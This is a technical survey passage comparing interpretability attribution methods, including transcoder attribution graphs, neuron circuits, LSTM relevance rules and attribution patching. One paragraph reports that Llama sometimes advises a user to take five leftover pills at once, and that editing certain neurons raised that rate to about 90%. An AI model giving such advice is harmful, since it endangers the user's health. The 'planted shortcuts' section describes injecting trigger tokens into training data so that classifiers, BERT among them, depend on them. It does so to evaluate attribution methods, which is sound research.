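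Suppose that a source feature on an earlier word has an activation of 3, and that an attention head gives that word a weight of 0.6. After the head's fixed weights have transformed it, the source's decoder vector has a product of 0.5 with the target's encoder vector. Normalisation along the way divides by 2 in total. The edge is

$$3 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \,/\, 2 = 0.45$$

If a second head gives the same word a weight of 0.2 and its product is −0.5, that path contributes −0.15, and the edge becomes 0.30. An edge adds up the contributions of every path that doesn't pass through other features, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

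The relevance path through an LSTM's memory cell has the same form, with the frozen forget gate in place of the attention weight. Suppose the memory holds 3, the next forget gate is 0.6, and the LSTM writes nothing new, which leaves 1.8. An output gate of 0.95 and a tanh ratio of 0.53 together pass on about half of this, and the classifier multiplies the result by a weight of 0.5. The memory's relevance is then 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45.

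The LSTM calculation relies on the tanh ratio, but the edge needs no such convention, because it ends at the target's pre-activation, the number to which the target feature applies its threshold. Apart from constant biases, the edges into a feature sum to exactly this number:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

This is conservation for every feature separately, whereas relevance propagation in an LSTM mostly used it for a single output.

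The edge gives the source's exact contribution to the target's pre-activation, but removing the source can change the target's activation by a different amount. Suppose the target has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.45 from the source and 0.65 from other sources. Its pre-activation is 1.1, so it is active. Without the source, the pre-activation would be 0.65 and the feature would switch off, so its activation would fall by 1.1, more than twice the value of the edge.

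### Fixed weights and features for combinations

Dunefsky and colleagues point out that circuits made of transcoder features separate into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not. In the example, the product of 0.5 comes from the model's and the transcoder's weights, while the other three numbers depend on the prompt. This suggests that one could read circuits directly from the weights, without choosing a prompt.

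Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights between features and found interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Rescaling each weight by how strongly the two features are active together removed many meaningless connections, but it also gave high scores to some connections with tiny weights.

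Linear edges also limit what a feature can represent in one step. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. If its pre-activation is a sum of one term for each operand, its pre-activations for these two problems add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. With a threshold of zero, the feature must also be active for at least one of the other two problems, whose sums are not 5. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular combinations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59, one such feature responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and contributed to a feature for sums ending in 5.

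An attribution graph can give an interaction its own node, much as contextual decomposition gave "not good" a score beyond those of its two words. The cross-terms that LSTM methods had to divide between a gate and a signal are hidden in the graph's feature thresholds. But some of these features may be products of the transcoder's training. Lindsey and colleagues mention evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but the attribution graphs did not recover this structure. They warn that a sparse dictionary can break a smooth geometric shape into many separate features.

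### Pruning

About a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues reduce it in three steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $M$.
2. Add up the strength of all direct and indirect paths, $B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$. A node's influence is its total effect in $B$ on the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Keep the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total.
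3. Score each remaining edge by its share of its target times the target's influence, and keep the edges that make up about 98%.

With these settings, a graph typically loses nine tenths of its nodes and all but one in 500 of its edges.

The percentages do not measure shares of the output, because the first step takes absolute values. Suppose an output receives edges of 6, −3 and 1, which sum to 4. Their influences are 60%, 30% and 10%. Keeping the first two nodes preserves 90% of the influence but gives an output of 3, or 75% of the original. Keeping only the first preserves 60% of the influence but gives 150% of the original output. An advantage of using absolute values is that features that reduce the output stay in the graph.

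Ge and colleagues keep the signs and prune during the backward pass. They stop the gradient at any feature whose attribution falls below a threshold, so earlier features get no credit for effects that pass through it. They prove that the attributions of the remaining starting nodes sum to the output of the pruned graph. On 20 prompts where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, this method recovered more of the output than pruning after the backward pass.

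A signed edge can also exceed 100% of its target's activation. Ge and colleagues examined a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets, using the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". At the first token inside the brackets, an opening-bracket feature supplied 104% of the activation. At the "3", where one of the two brackets had already closed, it supplied 314%, and a closing-bracket feature cancelled most of the excess.

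### How a model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with an example about a made-up organisation. They gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG".

The pruned graph has three main paths, one for each word whose initial the model still has to write. Features active on "Digital" have positive edges to features that promote a D as the first letter of the continuation. Likewise, "Analytics" leads to an A as the second letter, and "Group" to a G as the third. Some of these letter features lead to features for "DA" and "DAG", which raise the score of the correct token. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or inside one that starts with N, also raise that score.

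The edges from words to letters are like the one in the worked example. An attention head copies information from the position of "Digital" to the end of the prompt, where the letter feature reads it. Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the output, passing through attention heads but no other feature.

"National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph omits because it keeps attention patterns frozen. When they reversed the activations of the features for one of the other three words, the features for that word's initial weakened, as the graph predicted.

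Relevance propagation could have assigned scores to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but it could not have shown that the model converts each word into a letter with a place in the acronym. The LSTM methods could also assign credit to hidden units, and Lu and colleagues traced grammatical number to two neurons. But they knew in advance what to look for, because they changed only the number of the subject. The transcoder provides internal units that a researcher can label without knowing in advance what to look for, and it replaces the MLP with a linear path between them.

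Labelling still takes judgement. Three features for the word "digital" in different cases and contexts were active on "Digital", and Ameisen and colleagues merged them because only the word's first letter mattered here. They formed all such groups by hand after finding no automatic method that produced every grouping they needed.

### Graphs built on neurons

Ameisen and colleagues note that the same procedure works with the MLP's own neurons, which need no training and leave no reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs for Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations inside the gated MLP just before the last matrix mixes them.

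Without a transcoder, the path between two neurons includes the nonlinear parts of the MLP, so Arora and colleagues need rules for those parts. They use the backward pass of RelP, which they developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. Its frozen terms and its half rule for the product of a gated MLP's two branches both come from relevance propagation. Arora and colleagues cite the chapter on LSTMs by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues as one source for the half rule, and they prove that the rule restores conservation in a gated MLP.

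The half rule brings back a problem the transcoder had avoided, which is how to divide credit for a product between its factors. Suppose a neuron's gate branch is 2 and its other branch is 3. SiLU turns the 2 into 1.76, so the neuron's activation is 5.28. An earlier neuron supplied half of the gate branch and none of the other. The half rule credits that earlier neuron with 5.28 × ½ × ½ = 1.32. A rule that gives the gate no credit would assign it 0, and a rule that gives the gate all the credit would assign it 2.64. All three rules conserve the total, so linearity no longer determines the edge's value.

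The edge weight between two neurons is the source's activation times the modified gradient of the target. Arora and colleagues block the gradient at the MLPs in between, which leaves only the direct effect. They then multiply this weight by the target's attribution and divide by the target's activation. The result is how much of the final output flows along that edge.

To test which units give the smallest circuits, they used sentences in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. They kept the units with the highest attribution, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of entries in the MLP's output, but still larger than circuits made of SAE features. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced almost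 all of the preference, and neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits.

This is good evidence against the belief that neurons are too entangled to form small circuits, at least for verb agreement. The experiment did not include transcoders, so it does not show that neurons can replace them. Ameisen and colleagues had compared transcoders with neurons, but only by switching off weakly active neurons, without tracing a graph through them, so neither study compares a neuron graph with a transcoder graph.

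Arora and colleagues also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku first activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". In Llama, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the categories from Claude, including groups for Texas and for saying a capital. The match between two different models is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a blind grouping would be, because the researchers already knew the categories when they selected the 23 neurons.

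### Automatic groups and descriptions

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically selects, groups and labels neurons. For every neuron in a graph, it computes two lists of numbers. The first divides the neuron's activation among the preceding words, much as Hao did for an LSTM's choice between two verb forms. The second gives the neuron's contribution to each of the most likely next tokens.

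Two neurons belong in the same group if both of their lists are similar. The system combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean and counts negative ones as zero, so it doesn't group neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. A language model then writes several descriptions of each group, and a second model predicts the group's scores from each description. The system keeps the description that leads to the most accurate predictions.

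On eight groups from the Dallas example, the automatic descriptions of inputs were about as good as an expert's (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78). The automatic descriptions of outputs were better than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65), although the system could choose the best of 20 attempts. ADAG again found a group for Dallas and Texas when it was run from start to finish on 50 questions about state capitals. Switching this group off lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

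ADAG's input scores leave out the special marker at the beginning of the text. In the later layers, most of a neuron's activation traces back to this marker, perhaps because attention heads often attend to it by default. The scores of the remaining words therefore account for only part of the activation.

The researchers also studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. In the prompt, the user complains that the model's earlier advice was "ridiculous". The system found a group of 13 neurons active on the word "pills", and switching them off raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. Doubling the activations of another group, which responds to "ridiculous", raised the rate from 28% to 90%. The share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21% in the first case and to 13% in the second.

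### Open libraries and other kinds of model

Most researchers outside the large laboratories build transcoder graphs with Circuit Tracer, an open library that accepts both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally do better than per-layer ones, though not dramatically. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) adds software for training cross-layer transcoders on several chips at once and passes the trained transcoders to Circuit Tracer, so the edge formula and the frozen attention stay the same.

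Attribution graphs for models that also read images need starting nodes for the image embeddings, which Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. A feature active on an image token has no word to identify it, so they use maps of where the image encoder attends to help label it.

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in several steps, require larger changes. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, condition each transcoder on the current step and build a separate graph for each step. The image and the prompt have separate MLPs but share attention layers, so edges can cross between the two. The same feature may appear in a graph at many places in the image. Mazur and colleagues add these copies together, which preserves the total but can hide cancellations between places.

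Their model also multiplies each MLP's output by a gate. The gate is constant within a graph, so they include it in the edge weight. The gate depends on the current step and a summary of the prompt, so the prompt's words can change an edge through the gate without receiving any attribution for that change.

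## How the methods did on LSTMs when the right answer was known

The half rule, the signal-take-all rule and contextual decomposition all conserve the output, and each has its own justification, so theory alone is not enough to determine which is correct. Testing them on ordinary text classifiers is little help, because when a method gives a strange word a high score, either the method is wrong or the classifier really did rely on that word. Several groups therefore tested the methods on LSTMs for which they knew, or had good reason to believe, which inputs mattered.

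### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Each step of the input has two entries, one of which is zero. A number in the first entry counts, and a number in the second is a distractor. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & 0 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0 & 0.8 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The LSTM should output 1.5 if its task is addition and 0.3 if it is subtraction. The right attributions are 0.9 and 0.6 for addition, 0.9 and −0.6 for subtraction, and zero for every distractor.

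Each LSTM had one memory cell and 17 weights. The researchers trained on sequences of up to 10 steps, tested on sequences of 13 or 14, and kept 50 accurate models for each task. They correlated each method's scores with the true numbers.

| Method | Addition, first number | Addition, second number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number | Subtraction, share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
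| Correct answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Signal-take-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient × input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| Half rule | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Absolute rule | 7.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Proportional rule | 0.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

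All values are percentages. Occlusion replaces one input with zeros and measures the change in the output. The last column shows the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that fell on the two relevant numbers. The absolute and proportional rules put only about 15% there, about the same as spreading the scores evenly over all the steps would.

Four methods give almost perfect attributions for addition, but only two of them also work for subtraction. Order doesn't matter in addition, so an LSTM can keep its gates constant and add each number to its memory as it arrives. In subtraction, 0.9 raises the answer if it comes first and lowers it if it comes second. With constant gates and a signal that depends only on the current input, 0.9 would move the answer in the same direction in either position. The LSTM therefore has to treat a number differently once it has stored another, and Arras,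 Osman and colleagues say it uses its gates to do this.

They suggest that occlusion fails because the LSTM always saw two relevant numbers in training and behaves erratically when one is missing. This cannot be the whole explanation, since three quarters of occlusion's scores fell on distractors, and removing a distractor leaves both relevant numbers in place. But removing a distractor also creates a step with two zeros, which the LSTM never saw in training either.

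The researchers suspect that contextual decomposition did poorly because the gates were saturated, which would make its way of splitting a gate into parts inaccurate. Its rule for products may also contribute, because when the first number changes a gate that acts on the second, the rule leaves that joint effect out of both numbers' scores. The correlations varied widely among the 50 models, with standard deviations of 39 and 29 percentage points. The researchers do not seem to have put the method at a disadvantage, since they made a small correction to the published code that consistently improved its results.

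The test is easier for gradient × input than for the other methods because, for any given order, the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers. An LSTM that computes it accurately should therefore have slopes close to 1 and −1, however it works inside. Signal-take-all's success is more informative because it depends on how the LSTM routes the numbers through its gates and signals.

However, the task leaves out the most contested kind of input, the separate markers that indicate which numbers to add in the original adding problem. The researchers removed them because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get. A marker would probably act by opening a gate, and the rules disagree about how to treat gates.

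Signal-take-all also benefits from the LSTM having only one memory cell. In their chapter on the same experiment, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that its results get worse when the LSTM has more cells. They suspect that larger LSTMs also store the numbers' values in their gates, and say the same can happen in the addition task when all the numbers are positive. The near-perfect scores in the table therefore apply to an LSTM with few places to store information.

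### LSTMs with weights set by hand

Even in a 17-weight LSTM, researchers know what the network computes but not exactly how. Hao (2020) removed this uncertainty in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* by choosing all the weights by hand. Hao tested occlusion, three gradient methods and relevance propagation with the signal-take-all rule, and each gave at least one wrong answer.

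The simplest network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its gates are always open, and each a adds a fixed amount to its memory while each b subtracts the same amount. Gradient × input and integrated gradients correctly gave the a's positive scores and the b's negative ones. Signal-take-all gave a score of zero to every letter up to the last point where the string had equal numbers of a's and b's.

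The string "abb" shows why. In units of one letter, the memory goes from 1 to 0 to −1. At the last step the retained memory is 0 because the first two letters' contributions, +1 and −1, cancel. The epsilon rule therefore passes it no relevance, and those two letters get none, even though both affected the memory. Hao confirmed that the balanced memory was responsible by opening the gates slightly less, so that the memory did not return exactly to zero. With gates of about 0.999, only 22% of the test strings had such blank stretches, compared with 99.8% when the gates were almost completely open.

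The usual implementation of the signal-take-all rule causes this error, not the rule itself. The equivalent backward pass from Arras, Puri and colleagues freezes the gates and never divides by the value of the memory. It would give the three letters scores in the proportions +1, −1 and −1.

Another of Hao's results is harder to explain by the implementation. The network in this test detects certain pairs of letters, such as an a followed at any distance by a b, and counts the letters that complete a pair. In "acb", signal-take-all credited only the b, although the b counted only because of the earlier a. Occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients credited both. The a plays much the same role as the moneybag in the coin-collecting task, which signal-take-all also missed.

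Hao then deleted letters in order of their scores until no pair was left, and measured how much of the string this took:

| Method | Network that counts pairs | Network that tracks states |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Signal-take-all | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

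The two networks classify every string identically. The second one rewrites its whole memory at each letter, and both signal-take-all and gradient × input gave a score only to the last letter. On a fourth network, which predicts the next closing bracket, signal-take-all was the only method to give reasonable results. It highlighted the bracket that needed closing, while the gradient methods returned only zeros because the signals were completely saturated.

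Hao did not propose any of the methods compared, and no method performed best overall. The hand-set weights probably saturate these networks more completely than training would, so the failures show what can go wrong in an LSTM but not how often it does.

### Deleting words from film reviews

For trained text classifiers, researchers often check attributions by deleting words. Arras, Osman and colleagues did this on 1,849 sentences from film reviews, using an LSTM that sorts sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. In sentences the LSTM had classified correctly, they deleted the one, two or three words with the highest scores for the true class, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the words with the lowest scores for the true class, which should raise accuracy.

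The results are on a scale where 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 is the effect of deleting words chosen by occlusion scores based on the LSTM's probabilities.

| Method | Deleting the highest scores | Deleting the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probabilities | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, raw class scores | 96 | 50 |
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
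| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Proportional rule | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute rule | −1 | −1 |
| Half rule | −3 | 3 |

The gap between signal-take-all and contextual decomposition in the first column is too small to matter, since the standard deviations there were as high as 16. The gap between these two and the other product rules is large and consistent with the arithmetic test. Gradient × input did much worse here than in the arithmetic test, which fits the explanation that linear tasks are easy for it. The squared gradient did worse than chance at finding words that counted against the true class. It is never negative, so it gives its lowest scores to words that hardly matter.

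The deletion test favours occlusion, because occlusion also scores a word by removing it and measuring the change. The researchers acknowledge this by using occlusion as the top of their scale. Deletion also produces broken sentences unlike anything in the LSTM's training data, so its output on them may be weak evidence of how it processed the originals. Replacing the words with zeros gave similar results, but zeros are not natural input either.

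Leila Arras was the lead author of both this comparison and the paper that proposed its winning rule, signal-take-all. Murdoch and colleagues also tested their own method, contextual decomposition. Outside tests are more valuable when researchers have evaluated their own methods, though such results can still be right.

### An outside test with a different rule for products

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, appears to contradict these results. Their test removes a random set of $n$ inputs and checks whether the attributions of those inputs sum to the change in the output. They repeat this for a hundred random sets of each size and calculate the correlation between the summed attributions and the output changes. None of the methods they tested can make the two match for sets of every size unless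 the model behaves linearly, because one score per input cannot represent interactions between inputs.

DeepLIFT agreed closely with integrated gradients on most of their networks, but not on an LSTM that classified film reviews. Poerner and colleagues describe a related deletion experiment by the same group, in which occlusion and gradient × input did best on an LSTM, while relevance propagation and DeepLIFT did worse.

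An example from Ancona and colleagues themselves supports the objection, made by Arras, Osman and colleagues, to using ordinary gradients at the products:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$ the output is 2 × 2 = 4, and when both inputs are zero it is 0. Their version of DeepLIFT gives 4 to each input, a total of 8. Gradient × input produces the same double counting for any product, and DeepLIFT's treatment of activation functions does not cause it.

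Their version of relevance propagation also has a problem at the gates. It multiplies by the ratio of an activation function's output to its input, and a sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its input is near zero. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the sigmoid's slope is about 0.25. Signal-take-all avoids both problems because it assigns the product's relevance once and sends none of it through a sigmoid gate.

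The experiments are therefore good evidence against using ordinary gradients at the products, but not against signal-take-all. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that relevance propagation can give interesting results on LSTMs if the rule for products is adjusted. They object that this requires a special implementation, but the later version, which freezes the gates, needs only a small change to ordinary backpropagation.

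### Mixed documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues designed two tests that leave sentences intact. In both, a method scores a point if its top-ranked word is in the right place.

In the first test, they shuffled the sentences of many documents, joined them in groups of ten and had the LSTM classify each group. The word that an attribution method ranks highest should come from a document that belongs to the predicted class. They used Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, with two classes, and newsgroup posts, with 20 topics.

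The second test uses Wikipedia sentences cut off before a verb, where the LSTM has to predict whether the verb will be singular or plural. If the prediction is correct, the top word should be the subject. If it is wrong, the top word should be a noun with the predicted number, since such a noun probably misled the LSTM.

| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups | Subject found, correct predictions | Matching noun found, wrong predictions |
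|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 91% | 79% | 86% | 52% |
| DeepLIFT, gates held constant | 94% | 78% | 85% | 52% |
| Cell decomposition | 92% | 77% | 86% | 57% |
| LIMSSE | 93% | 83% | 67% | 55% |
| Occlusion, one word | 74% | 60% | 86% | 46% |
| Integrated gradients | 85% | 60% | 78% | 46% |
| Gradient × input | 81% | 59% | 73% | 46% |
| Random word | 70% | 22% | 27% | 12% |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 66% | 25% |

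Simple baselines score high on these tests. On Yelp, choosing a random word is right 70% of the time. In the agreement test, always choosing the last word finds the subject in 66% of cases, so an accuracy of 67% is barely better than the baseline.

LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues developed themselves, runs the classifier on thousands of random fragments of up to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs. It did best on the newsgroup posts, but it can't detect a link between a verb and a distant subject, so they do not recommend it for such tasks. They recommend relevance propagation and DeepLIFT for both kinds of task. They invented neither method, so their recommendation is better support for signal-take-all than good results in its inventors' own experiments would be.

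Cell decomposition did just as well on the LSTM. It asks how much of the memory at step $t$ will survive the later forget gates and reach the output, and credits each word with the increase over the previous step:

$$n_t = w \cdot \Big(o_T \odot \tanh\Big(\Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j\Big) \odot c_t\Big)\Big), \qquad a_t = n_t - n_{t-1}$$

Here $w$ holds the classifier's weights for the chosen class. Step $t$ adds $i_t \odot g_t$, multiplied by the later forget gates, to the value inside the tanh. Signal-take-all credits the same term on the direct path through the memory. All three methods that did well on both tests therefore treat gates as fixed weights.

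This is only indirect evidence for the rule, because Poerner and colleagues did not try giving the gates a share of the relevance. They chose to hold the gates constant after results from Ancona and colleagues suggested that including them would work badly. They also did not test contextual decomposition.

The agreement test also assumes that the LSTM uses the subject. In the study of grammatical dependencies, Hao objects that tests like this presuppose that a model works in an interpretable way and then give higher scores to methods that confirm it. Poerner and colleagues give an example where the assumption fails. In "few if any events in history", "few" is a good clue that the verb should be plural. They argue that such exceptions make the absolute percentages unreliable but not the comparison between methods. This holds only if the exceptions affect all methods equally, but a method that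 correctly pointed to "few" would score lower than one that always preferred nouns.

They also compared each method's top-ranked word with the words that people had marked as relevant in newsgroup posts. In posts tested with the LSTM, the top word was one of the marked words 74% of the time for signal-take-all and 14% for gradient × input. But people may miss what a classifier has learned. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so it is a useful clue that no human annotator would mark.

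Looking only at the top word leaves out how the rest of the score is distributed. Arras, Puri and colleagues, who later built an agreement test for transformers, also measure how much of the positive relevance falls on the subject.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues describe a way to know which tokens a classifier trained on real text relies on. They inserted invented tokens into some of the training examples and set the labels of those examples according to the tokens. LSTMs trained on this data classified new examples containing the tokens almost perfectly, while LSTMs trained on the original data did no better than chance, so the tokens must have determined the predictions.

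The simplest shortcut is a single token that indicates the class. In a second version, that token indicates the class only if another special token is also present, much as a signal passes only if a gate is open. In a third, the order of two tokens determines the class, so the LSTM has to retain which came first, as in the subtraction task.

| Method on LSTMs | Single token | Token that needs another | Ordered pair |
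|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 100% | 35–76% | 81–92% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 99–100% | 67–95% | 80–95% |
| Length of the gradient | 37–100% | 50–54% | 51–56% |

The percentages show what share of the planted tokens were among a method's top-ranked words, and the ranges cover three datasets. Gradient × input found every planted token in the single-token test but missed up to 65% of them when one token depended on the other, so a test with only one relevant word would have made it look reliable. On short film reviews with the dependent token, changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zeros to the embedding for unknown words raised its result from 72% to 87%.

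Bastings and colleagues did not test relevance propagation or contextual decomposition, so their results do not help to choose between the rules for gates. They repeated the experiment on BERT, where the order of the gradient methods reversed. The length of the gradient found 87% to 100% of the planted tokens, and gradient × input found only 29% to 59%. A method's success on LSTMs therefore does not reliably predict how well it will work on a transformer.

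## How well attributions in transformers predict interventions

Nobody knows in advance which parts of a large language model matter for a task, so researchers usually check attributions against activation patching. Many attribution methods are much better at ranking the parts with large patching effects above the rest than at predicting the size of each effect.

### A poor estimate and a good circuit

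Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching, which scores every connection between components using a single gradient. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they compared each connection's score with the effect of patching it. The scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" tests whether edge attribution patching scores can recover circuits that people had worked out by hand for three tasks: completing documentation, choosing between two names to complete a sentence (indirect object identification, or IOI), and completing a date range with a later year (greater-than). It compares the method with ACDC, an automated search that patches connections and removes the least important ones. Edge attribution patching separated the circuit's connections from the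 others better than ACDC on two of the tasks, but one version of ACDC did better on the third.

A method can estimate effects badly and still find the circuit. Suppose a circuit has three connections with patching effects of 1, 2 and 3, and three connections outside it have no effect. A method that scores the first three at 5, 3 and 2 and the others at 0 has an R² of 0.29 and reverses the order within the circuit. But keeping the three highest-scoring connections recovers the circuit exactly.

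ACDC also does more than rank connections by patching effect. It removes them one after another, so each removal affects what it measures next. People identified the reference circuits, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that this work is imperfect. So even if edge attribution patching matches those circuits better than ACDC does, that doesn't show that gradients measure effects better than patching. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the connections that edge attribution patching had kept worked better than edge attribution patching alone.

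The best-fit line between estimated and measured effects had a slope of 0.531, and the paper infers from this that the method makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope is weak evidence for this because, when two sets of scores have the same spread, the slope equals their correlation, which here is √0.27, or 0.52. A slope of 0.531 therefore mostly reflects noise.

### Errors on the most important components

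Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching on the five components with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. They tested 14 model-task combinations, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters and 35 to 280 prompts per combination.

| Task | Models | Error of attribution patching | Error after five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 15–22% | 3–18% |
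| Greater-than | 4 | 7–44% | 7–23% (three models) |
| Completing a fact | 5 | 42–69% | 32–64% |

The last column uses the researchers' own correction, which adds second derivatives. IOI is the most common test of new methods among these tasks, and the table suggests that good results on it may not carry over to factual prompts. The patches also differed between tasks. For IOI the researchers swapped names, but for the other two they replaced a word with a random one, which is less natural.

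Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to curvature in later layers, an explanation that fits the IOI results better than the factual ones. They also integrated the gradient along each head's own path, which should give the exact patching effect with enough steps. On factual prompts in the three smaller models, ten steps still left errors of 32% to 64%, almost the same as their correction did. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimates differ from the measurements for some reason other than curvature.

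Large errors again did not prevent a good ranking. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the error was 52%, but the ranking of heads had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with the ranking by patching, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was the highest correlation in the tests, and the lowest was 0.35, on Pythia-410M. For GPT-2 small on IOI, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads. One head that helps detect the repeated name fell from 7th place to 27th because its estimate was 4.4 times too small.

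Their reliability score, which flags estimates that may be wrong, gives many false alarms. They checked it on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. At the recommended threshold, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

Zhang and Wang also tested AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' method for reducing the errors that saturated attention and cancelling effects cause in attribution patching. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons. The second-order correction reduced these errors to 1.0% and 11.7%, with about three times as much computation as attribution patching.

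This is weak evidence against AtP\*. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version because there was no official code, and their description of one part, GradDrop, does not match the original. The original GradDrop repeats the backward pass for every layer. Zhang and Wang describe it as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes under the patch, and they list the whole AtP\* method as needing no more computation than attribution patching. AtP\* was also designed to avoid missing important components, and an average error does not measure how well it does that.

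### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how closely attribution patching and RelP, its variant based on relevance propagation, agree with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. Each cell gives the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
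| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

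The most striking improvement was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. A few extreme values can sharply lower this kind of correlation, though, so attribution patching may have failed badly in only a few places. In GPT-2 Small, its estimates were especially poor for the first MLP, which works almost like an extension of the word embeddings.

For attention outputs, RelP improved the correlation by at most 0.03 over attribution patching in five of the eight models and did slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching was already accurate in most of these cases. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP improved all three correlations, but none exceeded 0.63, which is a reason for caution about using RelP on still larger models.

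RelP's published rules include freezing the attention pattern, but the researchers did not use that rule in any of these eight models. They used the half rule only in the Qwen2 and Gemma models, since the others have no gated MLPs. The large gains in GPT-2 therefore come from freezing the normalising factor and from the rule for activation functions, so they are not evidence for any particular way of dividing a product between a gate and a signal.

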